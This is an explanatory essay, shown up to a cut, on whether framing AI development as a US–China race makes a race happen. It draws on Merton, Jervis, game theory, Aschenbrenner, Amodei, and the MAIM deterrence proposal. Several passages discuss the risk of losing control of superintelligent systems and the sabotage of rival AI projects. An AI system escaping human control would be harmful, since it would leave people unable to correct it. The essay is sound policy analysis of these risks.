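# Does Framing AI Development as a Race Make the Race Happen?

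## What is meant by an AI race and a self-fulfilling frame

Companies and governments often describe the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as a race, a contest that one side will win and the others will lose. That description is the *race frame*. In July 2025 the United States government published its national AI plan under the title "Winning the AI Race". The Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race*, a think-tank commentary, objected that such talk treats innovation as a zero-sum game, in which one side gains only what another loses. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes stronger versions from President Trump ("WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!") and from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which in 2024 asked for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system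 that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans.

The race frame matters mainly because it supports an argument against *holding back*, that is, slowing or pausing development for the sake of safety. The argument is that rivals will build the technology anyway, so holding back would only hand them the lead. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook made a version of this argument to the US Senate in 2018, saying that if America restricted facial recognition, American firms would fall behind Chinese ones. Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, told senators in 2023 that regulation might slow American industry so that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". Mateusz, who cites Altman's warning in a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, adds that advocates of racing commonly claim that China would race whatever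 the United States did, and that few argue that racing is worth doing even if it provokes China.

That last claim carries the argument, and it has to be true independently of what the speaker says and does. Rivals listen, though. Ever since Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, asked what harm race rhetoric might do, critics have suspected that the talk feeds the thing it describes. Rendall and colleagues put the worry concretely: China does not obviously look like a country racing to superintelligence now, but it may feel compelled to race if the American narrative takes hold. If so, "they will build it anyway" is true partly because people keep saying it, and those who said it first cannot use it as their excuse. (Someone who arrives later, when the rival really is building, may still have a perfectly good reason to hurry. This is one of the nastier features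 of the problem.)

### Three things called a race

People use the word for at least three different situations, and often slide between them within a sentence.

The mildest sense of "AI race" is ordinary commercial competition. Firms compete for customers, engineers and revenue, but no firm wins permanently, and the second-best can still be profitable. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026), at Cambridge, stresses that AI is what economists call a general purpose technology, one with so many uses that it can drive growth across a whole economy, and that a military metaphor hides this.

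In an arms race between states, each side builds weapons because the other does, and what matters is their relative strength. The race doesn't need an end point, so two states can continue it for decades and both end up poorer without either being ahead.

In the most literal sense, an AI race is a contest to be the first to build AGI, or superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human. The winner would supposedly gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined in 2014 for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Coming second might be worth nothing. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) identify two assumptions that might move the United States to enter the race: that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational actors that put survival first. They think the same assumptions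 make the race extremely dangerous to enter.

Sources disagree about whether there is a finish line. oiip's *The Great AI Game*, a 2026 analysis from an Austrian foreign-policy institute, treats the competition as two races and calls AI "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China. Harding, one of the speakers in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, denied that there is any point after which a nation can be said to have won. Nobody can yet check either claim, which makes belief unusually important in the finish-line sense of "race". A firm can count its customers and a state can count missiles, but the value of reaching AGI first is still theoretical.

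Mateusz says the finish-line sense became a prominent public argument in 2024, when the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei each published an influential essay and the US-China commission made its recommendation. Earlier talk was ambiguous at best. Altman's "faster progress" in 2023, for example, would fit any of the three senses. The motives are also mixed. PEASEC's *Arms Race or Innovation Race*, a research group's summary of an article by Stefka Schmid and colleagues, describes economic and security interests combined with a desire for status. Evidence for one sense of "race" may therefore not support another. A Chinese company selling a cheaper chatbot shows that commercial competition is real, but it shows very little about whether Beijing is trying to reach AGI before Washington does.

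A further distinction applies to all three senses. *Racing* means developing AI faster, or with less caution, than one would if no rival were doing so. *Race incentives* exist where going faster really is each player's best response to the others. People can race without race incentives. At an airport gate, for example, a few passengers stand up and others follow until there is a long queue, although everybody has a numbered seat and the plane leaves at the same time for all of them. They gain nothing by queuing early. If the overhead lockers hold only half the bags, however, the last to board lose something, and standing up early makes sense. The queue looks the same in both cases, so seeing laboratories hurry does not by itself show that hurrying benefits them. Katja Grace's *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) makes this point against the usual talk of an AI arms race.

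### Merton's bank and the three conditions

Merton's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) is the standard source for the idea of a prediction that makes itself true. It defines such a prophecy as "a false definition of the situation evoking a new behavior" that makes the false idea come true. Merton remarked that predictions can alter how people behave but not the orbit of Halley's comet.

His example is the Last National Bank, an invented bank that is sound in 1932. One Wednesday a false rumour spreads that it cannot pay, and some depositors believe it and queue to withdraw their money. Others see the queue and join it, because queuing takes only an afternoon and they might lose their savings if they wait. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, and by the end of Thursday this one is insolvent. The rumour caused the withdrawals that made it true. Merton called the result a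 "reign of error", because the people who spread the rumour will cite the bank's failure as proof that they were right all along.

He also gave an example closer to an AI race, in which two nations come to believe that war between them is inevitable. Each responds to the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" moves of its own, their stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps cause it.

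A claim that the race frame is self-fulfilling therefore has to meet three conditions:

1. The belief in a race was not already true when people first held it.
2. The belief changed what they did.
3. The changed conduct made the belief true.

In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Biggs (2011) breaks the process into much the same steps and contrasts it with the ordinary case, in which people believe something because it is true. The two differ in whether the outcome would change if the belief changed and everything else stayed the same. It would for a sound bank brought down by a false rumour, but not for a bank that was already insolvent.

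All three conditions are harder to establish than they look. The first is difficult because it is often unclear what a rival would have done unprovoked. Biggs therefore refers to beliefs that are false *or arbitrary*, meaning that a different belief would have created a different reality. On that reading, critics of the race frame need to show that a different American expectation would have led to a different outcome, but they need not prove that China once had no ambitions.

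The second condition fails when the belief is only an excuse. Merton applied his idea mainly to racial discrimination. He argued that white Americans thought Black Americans intellectually inferior, denied them decent schooling, and then cited the results as evidence. Biggs doubts that the belief caused the discrimination, and suspects that it rationalised hatred and fear. One can raise the same doubt about a company that would build as fast as it could for profit anyway, and that mentions China only when a senator proposes a rule. Insincere talk can still do harm, though. On Biggs's account, a politician who cynically provokes another state can set off a self-fulfilling prophecy as long as the public takes the threat as genuine, so the belief that matters may be the listeners' rather than the speaker's.

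The third condition is in doubt even for bank runs. Reviewing the economic research, Biggs found good evidence that runs forced sound American banks to suspend withdrawals in the panic of 1893, but little evidence that runs often destroyed solvent banks. In the Chicago panic of 1932, the setting of Merton's parable, the banks that failed already differed in their finances from those that survived. A panic can do damage without being the reason a bank fails. Likewise, race talk could have made AI development somewhat faster and more careless without creating the competition, which is a weaker claim than critics usually make.

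Biggs also requires that the people involved misunderstand their own part in the outcome. British drivers keep left because other British drivers do, and they know it, so he calls this a convention rather than a self-fulfilling prophecy. By that standard, two rivals who openly told each other "we hurry only because you do" would not be in a self-fulfilling prophecy either. The distinction matters little to the AI dispute, since their hurry would be just as dangerous.

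A prediction can also change people's behaviour in a way that prevents the predicted event. Merton calls this a "suicidal prophecy" in a footnote. Some people who speak of an AI race presumably hope to frighten everyone out of it. In principle, the race frame could encourage racing or discourage it, and only evidence can settle which.

### The security dilemma and two games

Rivals can also end up in a contest that none of them wanted through their own actions, without a false rumour to start it. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the standard account. Many of the steps that make one state safer make others less safe, and the others respond in kind. This is the *security dilemma*. Householders don't face it when they put bars on their windows, because the bars alarm only burglars. Britain, however, needed a large navy to protect its shipping lanes, and a navy of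 that size inevitably threatened every country with a coast, trade or colonies. Jervis notes that the British often overlooked this, while the Germans were well aware of it. Rendall and colleagues expect superintelligence to create an intense security dilemma, since some writers argue that the first state to have it could take over the world.

Unlike the run on Merton's bank, a security dilemma can be driven by accurate beliefs. Each side may correctly judge what the other's ships or data centres could do, and any mistake it makes may be only about how the other intends to use them.

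How much beliefs and talk can matter depends on what the players want. Game theorists call the value a player puts on an outcome its *payoff*, but only how each player ranks the outcomes matters here. Two games come up often in writing on AI races. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, each player does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would rather both hold back than both race. In the *assurance game*, or stag hunt, each player prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. The name "stag hunt" comes from Rousseau's hunters, who can trap a stag if they all stay at their posts but will lose it if one runs off after a rabbit.

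| For each player | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best | I race, the other holds back | Both hold back |
| Second | Both hold back | I race, the other holds back |
| Third | Both race | Both race |
| Worst | I hold back, the other races | I hold back, the other races |

The two orders differ only in their top two rows. If the players meet once, a player in the prisoner's dilemma should race whatever he expects his rival to do, but in the assurance game his best choice depends on what he expects. Jervis saw that talk can change these expectations. If a hunter says he doubts the others, he gives them reason to doubt him. They are then more likely to leave their posts, which gives him more reason to leave his.

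Jervis also found a case in which an analysis left out one of the possible outcomes. In 1903 a British army memorandum assessed a railway to Seistan, on the Persian-Afghan border, where Russia might build one too. If only Britain built, it would gain a defensive advantage at considerable cost. If only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money to be no better off than before. The memorandum therefore favoured building, but it never listed the possibility that neither side would build. Jervis thought this omission strongly biased the analysis.

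By the memorandum's reckoning, the missing outcome, in which both sides hold back, was better for Britain than both sides building, since it cost nothing. Whether it was also better than Britain building alone depends on whether the advantage was worth the money, which the author had no reason to consider. If "both hold back" is removed from the table, the two columns become identical, so a government that never considers joint restraint cannot tell which game it is in and will race in either. "They will build it anyway" goes further by removing every row in which the other side holds back. Racing is the better of the two remaining rows in both games.

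Writers on AI take three main positions on how far the race frame is self-fulfilling. Critics of the frame, following Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, hold that describing AI development as a race helps to produce one. Its defenders answer that companies and states were already competing and would continue whatever the competition was called, so people who speak of a race are only describing what they see. Other critics object to the models behind the frame, which treat each laboratory or state as a *unitary player*, a single agent with one set of preferences and a clear view of the stakes. These models may therefore show incentives to race where the actors are racing without them.

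## The case that race talk helps create the race

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote their paper in late 2017, the year China's government announced that it wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030. They treated talk of a race and an actual race as separate hazards. They warned that the two could between them encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, and could make conflict more likely.

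It is useful to keep the hazards apart because the remedies differ. Rivals who really are racing need an agreement that each of them can trust, which is hard to get. Talk is easier to change, since a minister or a researcher can stop calling something a race without anyone else's permission. This may be why the two authors discuss what the research community can do. Researchers had some leverage, too, because companies were competing for a limited supply of them. (The paper also sketches other ways to describe the rush to build AI, ones meant to encourage collaboration.)

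Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged that the rhetoric "also reflects real shifts in strategy", and gave the competition for researchers and the Chinese announcement as examples. But even an accurate description can worsen what it describes. If a newspaper correctly reports a slight petrol shortage, drivers may fill their tanks early and empty the pumps by evening. Critics of the race frame can likewise argue that talk of a race intensifies competition in AI, while accepting that some competition was there first.

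### A narrower target in 2025

By 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh had a sharper version, in a paper titled *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. The fiction, as Transformer reports it, is the story of a race between the United States and China towards a decisive strategic advantage. He considers it dangerous because it distorts reality and because it could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. (Transformer's article isn't independent support for this, since its author has written a study of race rhetoric with him.)

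Ó hÉigeartaigh uses "fiction" in a narrow sense. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes a passage in which he lists the assumptions behind the strong version of the story, including that AI can speed up AI research and that, past a certain point, the leader can keep its lead indefinitely or even widen it. He calls it "plausible" that AI will at some point let the leader consolidate its advantage for good. He also accepts that some people are hurrying, but denies that China is racing them, as the headline of his article *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* states.

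According to Transformer, American policymakers and technology leaders cast China as a rival in the race to AGI by projecting their own fears and dreams of AGI onto it. American alarm began with a real document, the Chinese plan of 2017, but a government can want to lead the world in AI without trying to build superintelligence first. A country could lead by using AI in more factories and hospitals than its rivals.

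Ó hÉigeartaigh's concession about the prize both strengthens and weakens the case against race talk. If a lasting advantage is plausible, the talk is more dangerous, because it could persuade a government that has ignored the possibility to start racing. But that government could also reach the same conclusion by watching AI systems improve, without hearing any American speeches. Critics who blame the talk therefore have to argue that it brings the realisation sooner, or in a more frightening form, than the technology alone would have. That is plausible for 2017, when there was little to watch, but it gets harder to maintain as the systems improve.

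### How talk could produce racing

Critics have described at least four channels through which talk could produce racing, and the most direct is the rival's expectations. Werner (2024) describes this channel in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*. American AI companies tell the officials in Washington who write rules and hand out money that whoever leads in AI will gain a decisive and perhaps irreversible hold over the global order. The Chinese government can hear this too. If it believes the companies, it can reasonably try to catch up or, if it can't, to stop AI development altogether. It then does something aggressive, which Americans take as confirmation, and they speed up. Stopping development, in Werner's account, could mean disrupting the production of advanced chips or even trying to seize Taiwan, so this channel can lead to war as well as to racing.

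Werner's logic is better than her evidence. Her examples of Chinese reactions include export limits on gallium and germanium, two materials used in chips, and a $47.5 billion fund for the domestic chip industry. She presents both as retaliation for American restrictions on trade and technology, so they were responses to policy and not obviously to anything a chief executive said. The fund was also the third of its kind in a decade. She dates the change in the companies' tone to about 2022, so the earlier funds can't have been a reaction to that change.

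Rendall and colleagues help explain why talk might matter more for AI than for older weapons. A state can count its rival's planes and missiles, but they point out that AI is hard to count and that assessments of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. A government therefore has to judge its rival partly by what the rival says it is doing. Rendall and colleagues add that a fear can do damage even if it is mistaken. Analysts disagree about whether a superintelligence could find an enemy's submarines or build a leak-proof missile defence, but a state that worries it could may be quick to strike in a crisis.

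Critics of race talk also have an argument for readers who care only about American interests. At most one side can win a race to superintelligence, and it may not be the United States. If China isn't yet racing, an American leader or essayist who provokes it into starting has made America's position worse. In a widely read 2024 essay, Leopold Aschenbrenner warned that the Chinese Communist Party would, in Transformer's paraphrase, "[wake] up to AGI". The Party seems likely to have seen the essay too. Aschenbrenner could reply that the Party would have woken up anyway, so he was right to warn his own side. The disagreement is about what China would have done otherwise, which analysing the rhetoric can't settle.

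Race talk can also lead a country to weaken its own safety rules. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the claim that a nation must abandon safety oversight to win the AI race. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, quotes an example from Vice President Vance, who worried that if America paused to deal with safety, its people might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." A country that drops its safeguards because it thinks a rival is hurrying has begun to race, whether or not the rival is. CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, had already argued that the perception of a race would prompt everyone to rush to deploy unsafe systems, and it considered this a greater danger than losing.

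Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that sacrificing safeguards for speed makes sense only if extra speed produces a lasting lead, safety rules slow developers down substantially, and the lead is worth more to national security than the lost safeguards. He rejects all three premises.

Abiri argues against the idea of a lasting lead by citing figures that show the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. This is a good reply to someone who expects a lead to last for decades, but a weaker one to someone who thinks a brief lead could settle the race. Amadori and colleagues quote Aschenbrenner's view that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive if AI begins to improve itself rapidly. On that view, the lead only has to exist at the right moment. A shrinking gap would then be a reason to go faster, so Abiri and his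 opponents can accept the same figures and draw opposite conclusions.

Abiri argues that rules need not do much harm to competitiveness, relying partly on the example of environmental regulation. He cites a 2017 review which found that its effects on competitiveness were generally small, and he credits environmental standards with creating the carmakers Tesla and BYD. This is somewhat reassuring about rules on testing or disclosure, but it doesn't apply to a pause, which is meant to slow developers down. His argument supports regulating AI while competing, which is a smaller demand than holding back and easier to defend.

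He argues that weaker oversight harms security in three periods. In the near term, it makes disinformation and cyberattacks easier. Later, it puts the means to make biological weapons within reach of many more people, and in the long run it removes the tools people would need to keep AGI under control. These harms could fall on the country that deregulates even if it is winning. They are also the reason for his title, because when every country races for advantage, all of them become more vulnerable.

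The argument doesn't always succeed. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, whose supporters warned that America would otherwise lose to China, but Congress never enacted it. When the argument does succeed, it probably also strengthens Werner's loop, because a foreign government can dismiss a speech as salesmanship more easily than it can dismiss Washington's repeal of a safety rule.

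Third, race talk can affect who gets listened to inside each country. Transformer reports an account from Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, who was in Shanghai for an AI conference in the summer of 2025 when the White House published its AI plan. The plan's opening line says the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. A Chinese participant told one meeting that this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Something similar happened in Washington the following year, when conservatives accused Senator Bernie Sanders of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials after he appeared on a panel with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation on AI regulation.

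If this happens on both sides, hawks in each capital can cite the hawks in the other as their best evidence. A government's policy can then shift towards racing without anyone changing his mind, because different people are winning the arguments. The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. It rests on one remark at one meeting, and a Chinese advocate of guardrails talking to foreigners has some reason to say that the obstacle is in Washington. Sanders came under attack, as senators often do, but the episode doesn't show that he lost any votes over it.

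The last channel is repetition by those who gain from race talk. According to the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, the idea of an arms race with China brings AI companies government patronage and shelters them from regulation, because calls for accountability start to look like attacks on the national interest. The institute says the idea also helps make these companies "too strategically important" to fail, much as governments came to treat large banks. Companies have applied the idea quite broadly. OpenAI, for example, has argued that letting AI developers use copyrighted work under a wider "fair use" exception is a matter of national security.

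Werner calls this process *securitisation*, a term from international relations. A speaker presents an issue as a threat to the nation's existence, and measures that would normally be rejected become acceptable. This works only if the audience agrees that the threat is real. She thinks AI companies invoked China because it is practically the only subject that can still get both American parties to support public spending.

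Unlike the other channels, repetition produces little racing directly, apart from the building that public money pays for. It mostly keeps the other channels going. A claim with weak evidence tends to fade if nobody profits from it, but it can survive for a long time if it unlocks subsidies. The AI Now Institute describes how talk of a US-China race went from "a sporadic talking point" to something closer to an institution, which joint projects between government, the military and industry now sustain.

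### Which channels need the frame to be false

A self-fulfilling prophecy, in Merton's sense, starts from a false belief, but most of the channels can also operate when the belief is true. The table separates the two cases, with the United States as the country where the talk occurs and China as the rival.

| Channel | If China is not racing | If China is already racing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expectations | Talk can start a race | Talk can at most speed up a race that exists |
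| Regulation | Americans give up safeguards and get nothing for them | Americans give up safeguards for extra speed, which may or may not be worth it |
| Standing | Cautious people lose arguments they should have won | Cautious people lose arguments about pausing, and probably about testing and oversight too |
| Repetition | Companies profit from a falsehood | Companies profit from a truth |

Only the first row depends heavily on the frame being false, and then only in its strong form, in which the talk creates a race that would not otherwise have existed. Nobody can provoke a rival into doing what it is already doing flat out. Werner accepts this. She allows one situation in which AI companies might reasonably raise the alarm: China has fully committed itself and is moving as fast as it can, while Washington lags behind. When she wrote, public benchmarks suggested that China was about a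 year behind, so she thought the exception did not apply. (She also believes that AI is too powerful for America to let its rivals lead in it. Her quarrel is with how companies talk about this, and she shows that someone can share the hawks' premise and still want them to be quieter.)

The other rows require only that people believe the frame. Abiri bases his whole article on this point. He asks whether deregulation would deliver security even if the competition is real, and he does not debate whether "arms race" is an apt metaphor. A reader who is certain that China is racing can therefore accept his argument in full.

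But the right-hand column also weakens the critics' main claim. If China really is racing, then an American official who drops a safety rule is responding to China's conduct, not to the talk about it. Critics can still say that he responded badly. But to claim that the *talk* caused the racing, they would have to show that it added to what China's conduct would have caused anyway. The petrol report did have an added effect, because it set off a larger rush than the shortage justified. Race talk may do the same if it persuades officials that a modest commercial rivalry is a contest for world domination, or that any rule means defeat.

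Critics often switch between claiming that the frame creates the race and claiming only that it makes an existing competition faster and more careless. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh started closer to the milder claim, since they conceded that there were real shifts in strategy, whereas the phrase "dangerous fiction" suggests that the talk creates the race. The milder claim is easier to defend and still serious, because much of the harm that critics fear comes from the carelessness.

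### Whether it matters who profits

Much of the writing against the race frame points out who benefits from it, but people who benefit from a claim may still be right. Their profits are not evidence of what Beijing is doing, and neither is their sincerity. Transformer grants that some advocates of the race story are true believers with legitimate concerns, and Werner finds in the early writings of Altman and Amodei "a deep conviction that AI is a winner-take-all game".

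The objection is right, but a speaker's interests still affect how strong his word is as evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a senator thinks there is a 30% chance that China is racing to AGI, and a chief executive tells him that it is. Suppose also that the executive would certainly say this if it were true, and would have a 90% chance of saying it if it were false. The senator should then move from 30% to about 32%. Even if the executive is right, the senator has learned almost nothing from him, because the executive would probably have said the same thing either way.

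Repetition makes this worse. Such executives are not independent witnesses, because they have the same incentive, attend the same hearings and read each other's essays, so the fortieth should barely change the senator's estimate. If he treats all forty as independent, the same arithmetic raises his estimate to about 97%. In practice, it is difficult to treat forty repetitions of a claim as one. Repetition can therefore make a claim backed by almost no evidence seem like common knowledge, whether or not the claim is true.

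Claims from the other side call for the same caution. AI Now Institute notes that the arms race has also hurt part of the industry, because American limits on chip exports have closed off a huge market for companies such as Nvidia and Oracle. This gives Nvidia a commercial reason to play down the contest with China. A senator should be as wary of its reassurances as of a defence contractor's warnings. Nvidia has also been promoting "sovereign AI", the idea that every nation should produce its own AI, which would give the company more governments to sell chips to. The export limits also count against the simplest version of the critics' story, in which industry invents a threat and government responds by giving it money, because officials acted on the threat in a way that hurt one of the industry's richest companies.

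Sometimes the audience does discount such claims. In 2017, Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of public dollars to keep up, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites. One of the officials later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". That conclusion was about OpenAI, and the official would have needed different evidence to draw one about China.

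## The case that competition is real whatever it is called

People who think the competition is real expect that little would change if every executive, senator and official stopped saying "race" tomorrow. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would still be selling similar products to the same customers, their investors would still want a return, and the American and Chinese armed forces would still distrust each other. The official who took Altman's warning for a sales pitch may have been right about Altman, but rivals still compete when one of them exaggerates.

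Defenders of the race frame claim that the incentives to compete come from markets, capital and rivalry between states, so what people call the competition makes no difference. They also advise paying attention to the contest, because a side that stops doing so may lose. One can accept the claim about incentives and reject much of the advice, and some of the writers who insist most firmly that the rivalry is real think that trying to win it outright would be a disaster.

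### What moves companies

The defenders' best evidence comes from companies. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Google had not yet made an all-out bet on AI and looked far behind. A year and a half later it was "putting up a very serious fight", as Leopold Aschenbrenner puts it in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his book-length essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). On this telling, a rival's product changed Google's plans, and no speech about a race was necessary. (Aschenbrenner makes the remark in passing. It is not Google's own account of its decisions.)

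The technical lead in AI has changed often since early 2024. The research institute Epoch AI tracks it with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and that no model has led for as long since. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, published by The Decoder, reports that the lead changed 17 times between then and the end of June 2026, and that the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. Epoch counted models rather than companies, so a company that replaces its own best model adds to the total. The figures are therefore a better measure of how fast the frontier moves than of how often one company passes another.

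Leading companies also have imitators close behind them. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. In *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, Epoch reports that the best open models small enough for a consumer graphics card lag the frontier by a year or less, and concludes that a company would struggle to keep a market advantage if its models' capabilities stayed fixed. If a company stopped improving its models for a year, its customers might be able to run equally good ones on their own computers. Companies would therefore have a reason to keep developing even if nobody had ever mentioned China.

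Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company promises to have in place as its models become more capable, takes its rivals' position into account. The version that took effect in February 2026 dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is a clear statement that rivals determine the pace of development, but it is the company's own account of its motives, and believing that rivals wouldn't stop is convenient for a company. Competition also didn't rule out every pause, since both Anthropic and OpenAI halted some training in the summer of 2026.

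Critics of the race frame concede much of this. Ó hÉigeartaigh, the best-known critic of talk about a race with China, says that American companies *are* racing to AGI. A Chinese rival is therefore not needed to explain why those companies are hurrying, and his view conflicts with the claim that talk about China created the whole contest.

But the concession also weakens the argument against regulation that the race frame usually supports. If the competitors are all American companies, Congress can slow them all with one law without changing their relative positions. An executive who replies that China would then catch up needs evidence about China, because rivalry between American companies doesn't show that. Epoch AI offers some evidence. It finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, while Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months,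 with gaps ranging from four to fourteen. A seven-month gap is small enough to worry about, but it is a measure of what Chinese companies can do and doesn't show what they are aiming at.

### What a lead is supposed to buy

Aschenbrenner's case for attending to China starts with how superintelligence would change warfare. He draws a comparison with the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with a 20-to-30-year technological lead destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 deaths, and Iraq had between 20,000 and 50,000. He argues that if billions of automated scientists could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, a lead of one to three years might be just as decisive, even against a rival with nuclear weapons.

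He gives reasons to expect the Chinese Communist Party to recognise the importance of AGI, though he does not say that China was already racing when he wrote. He predicts that AI systems will improve in dramatic leaps, revenue will grow explosively, and companies will build trillion-dollar computing clusters, and that both Washington and Beijing will notice. The data centres would be enough to alert Beijing even if essayists like him wrote nothing.

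He thinks China could compete once it recognized the importance of AI. It could already make older but adequate chips, and in the previous decade it had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. It could also steal what it lacked, because American laboratories guarded their secrets so poorly. Much of his advice is therefore about security rather than speed. Someone who thinks of AI as ordinary innovation may not see why a start-up should protect its work from a foreign intelligence service. The race frame can make that need easier to see, a benefit critics seldom acknowledge.

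Aschenbrenner also argues that a lead would let AI developers be more cautious. He expects AI systems to start improving AI research rapidly, a period he calls the *intelligence explosion*, and he thinks developers may then need to stop for six months, or turn much of their computing power over to making sure that the systems do what people intend. In his view, they could do this with a two-year lead but would be too frightened to try with a lead of two months. He doesn't think a treaty would help, because any government that took the danger seriously enough to sign would also see how much it could gain by breaking the treaty. His remaining hope is that the democracies get well ahead and "cash in" part of their lead when it matters.

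These numbers are a problem for Aschenbrenner's argument. Epoch's average gap between American and Chinese models is seven months, so a six-month delay would use up nearly all of it, and at its narrowest the gap would not have covered the delay. An American company has a smaller lead, because its nearest rivals are other American companies. Seven weeks at the top understates that lead, since a company's own next model can displace its current one, but six months is more than three times as long. Aschenbrenner could reply that the companies won't be acting separately. In the summary of his essay, Aschenbrenner (2024) predicts some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because "no startup can handle superintelligence". A single national project could use the national lead as it chose. In that case, though, much of the benefit he credits to the lead would come from putting the companies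 under one authority, and a law binding all of them might achieve the same without the project.

His premises are also in tension. If being a few months ahead could decide everything, a government will be very reluctant to give up six months of its lead.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a milder argument in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He saw no strong reason to think that AI would favour democracy or peace by itself, so he proposed an "entente strategy" as his current guess at the best approach. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly, and deny its adversaries chips and chipmaking equipment. Once it had a clear advantage, perhaps only a temporary one, it would use AI for military superiority while offering to share the benefits with any country that supported it. More and more countries would accept, until even the worst adversaries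 found it better to stop competing and do the same.

Amodei needs only a temporary lead, because he hopes to turn it into a settlement. But until then, the adversary faces years in which the coalition cuts off its chips and builds "robust military superiority". Jervis's security dilemma applies to democracies too, and a country that doubts the promised benefits will try to build its own AI faster. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark argued that the strategy is fundamentally flawed and goes against US national security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. Amodei later added the condition that democracies should use AI only in ways that would not make them more like their autocratic adversaries, in an essay described in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. By September 2026 he was also calling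 on the industry to coordinate its pace.

### Rivals who would stop the winner

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) takes the rivalry between states seriously but concludes that nobody should try to win it. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They start from an old premise of international relations, that states have no authority above them and so must rely on their own strength. They argue that governments see AI as a route to military dominance, and that voluntary pauses "cannot change this reality".

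"Superintelligence Strategy" rejects a voluntary moratorium because its supporters expect governments to stop when AI systems show dangerous abilities such as hacking, and those are the abilities that armed forces want. Without verification, each side would suspect the other of secret work and carry on. The paper also rejects an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence. Satellites could easily spot the project's desert compound, and China would not wait to see whether the Americans gained the power to dictate terms to everybody or lost control of the system and put everybody in danger.

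Hendrycks and colleagues expect *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), a counterpart to nuclear deterrence. A state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, at first with covert operations or cyberattacks and as a last resort by striking the data centres. They believe that the leading powers are already in this situation, and they suggest ways to keep it stable, such as building data centres far from cities and making clear in advance which provocations would bring which responses. The idea of attacking a rival before it gets ahead has a precedent in the early 1960s, when the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme.

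Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officials in an AI race might tolerate a more than ten percent risk of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind. By comparison, before the first atomic test, Robert Oppenheimer asked the physicist Arthur Compton what chance of igniting the atmosphere would be acceptable, and Compton said three in a million.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) do not count MAIM as racing, and they accept that working deterrence would prevent a race. They object that MAIM might not stay safe. If developers learned to protect their projects against hacking and other sabotage, a rival could threaten only missile strikes, and might have to choose between launching them and letting the project finish.

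MAIM fits poorly with the idea that words make no difference. A rival deciding whether to sabotage a data centre has to judge whether it is meant for selling software or for achieving global dominance, and the two kinds look alike from above. If an official has announced that he is racing for global dominance, the rival has more reason to suspect the second purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues can answer that a large enough project would cause alarm however tactfully its owners described it. For smaller or more ambiguous projects, the description might matter a good deal.

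### When speed pays in RAND's model

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for RAND, an American policy research organisation, states the defenders' claim about incentives precisely enough to check. Its model leaves out rhetoric. Two countries choose once, at the same time, between a "baseline" pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to managing risk. The model assumes that both know the stakes and see them the same way, and that exactly one of them will develop AGI.

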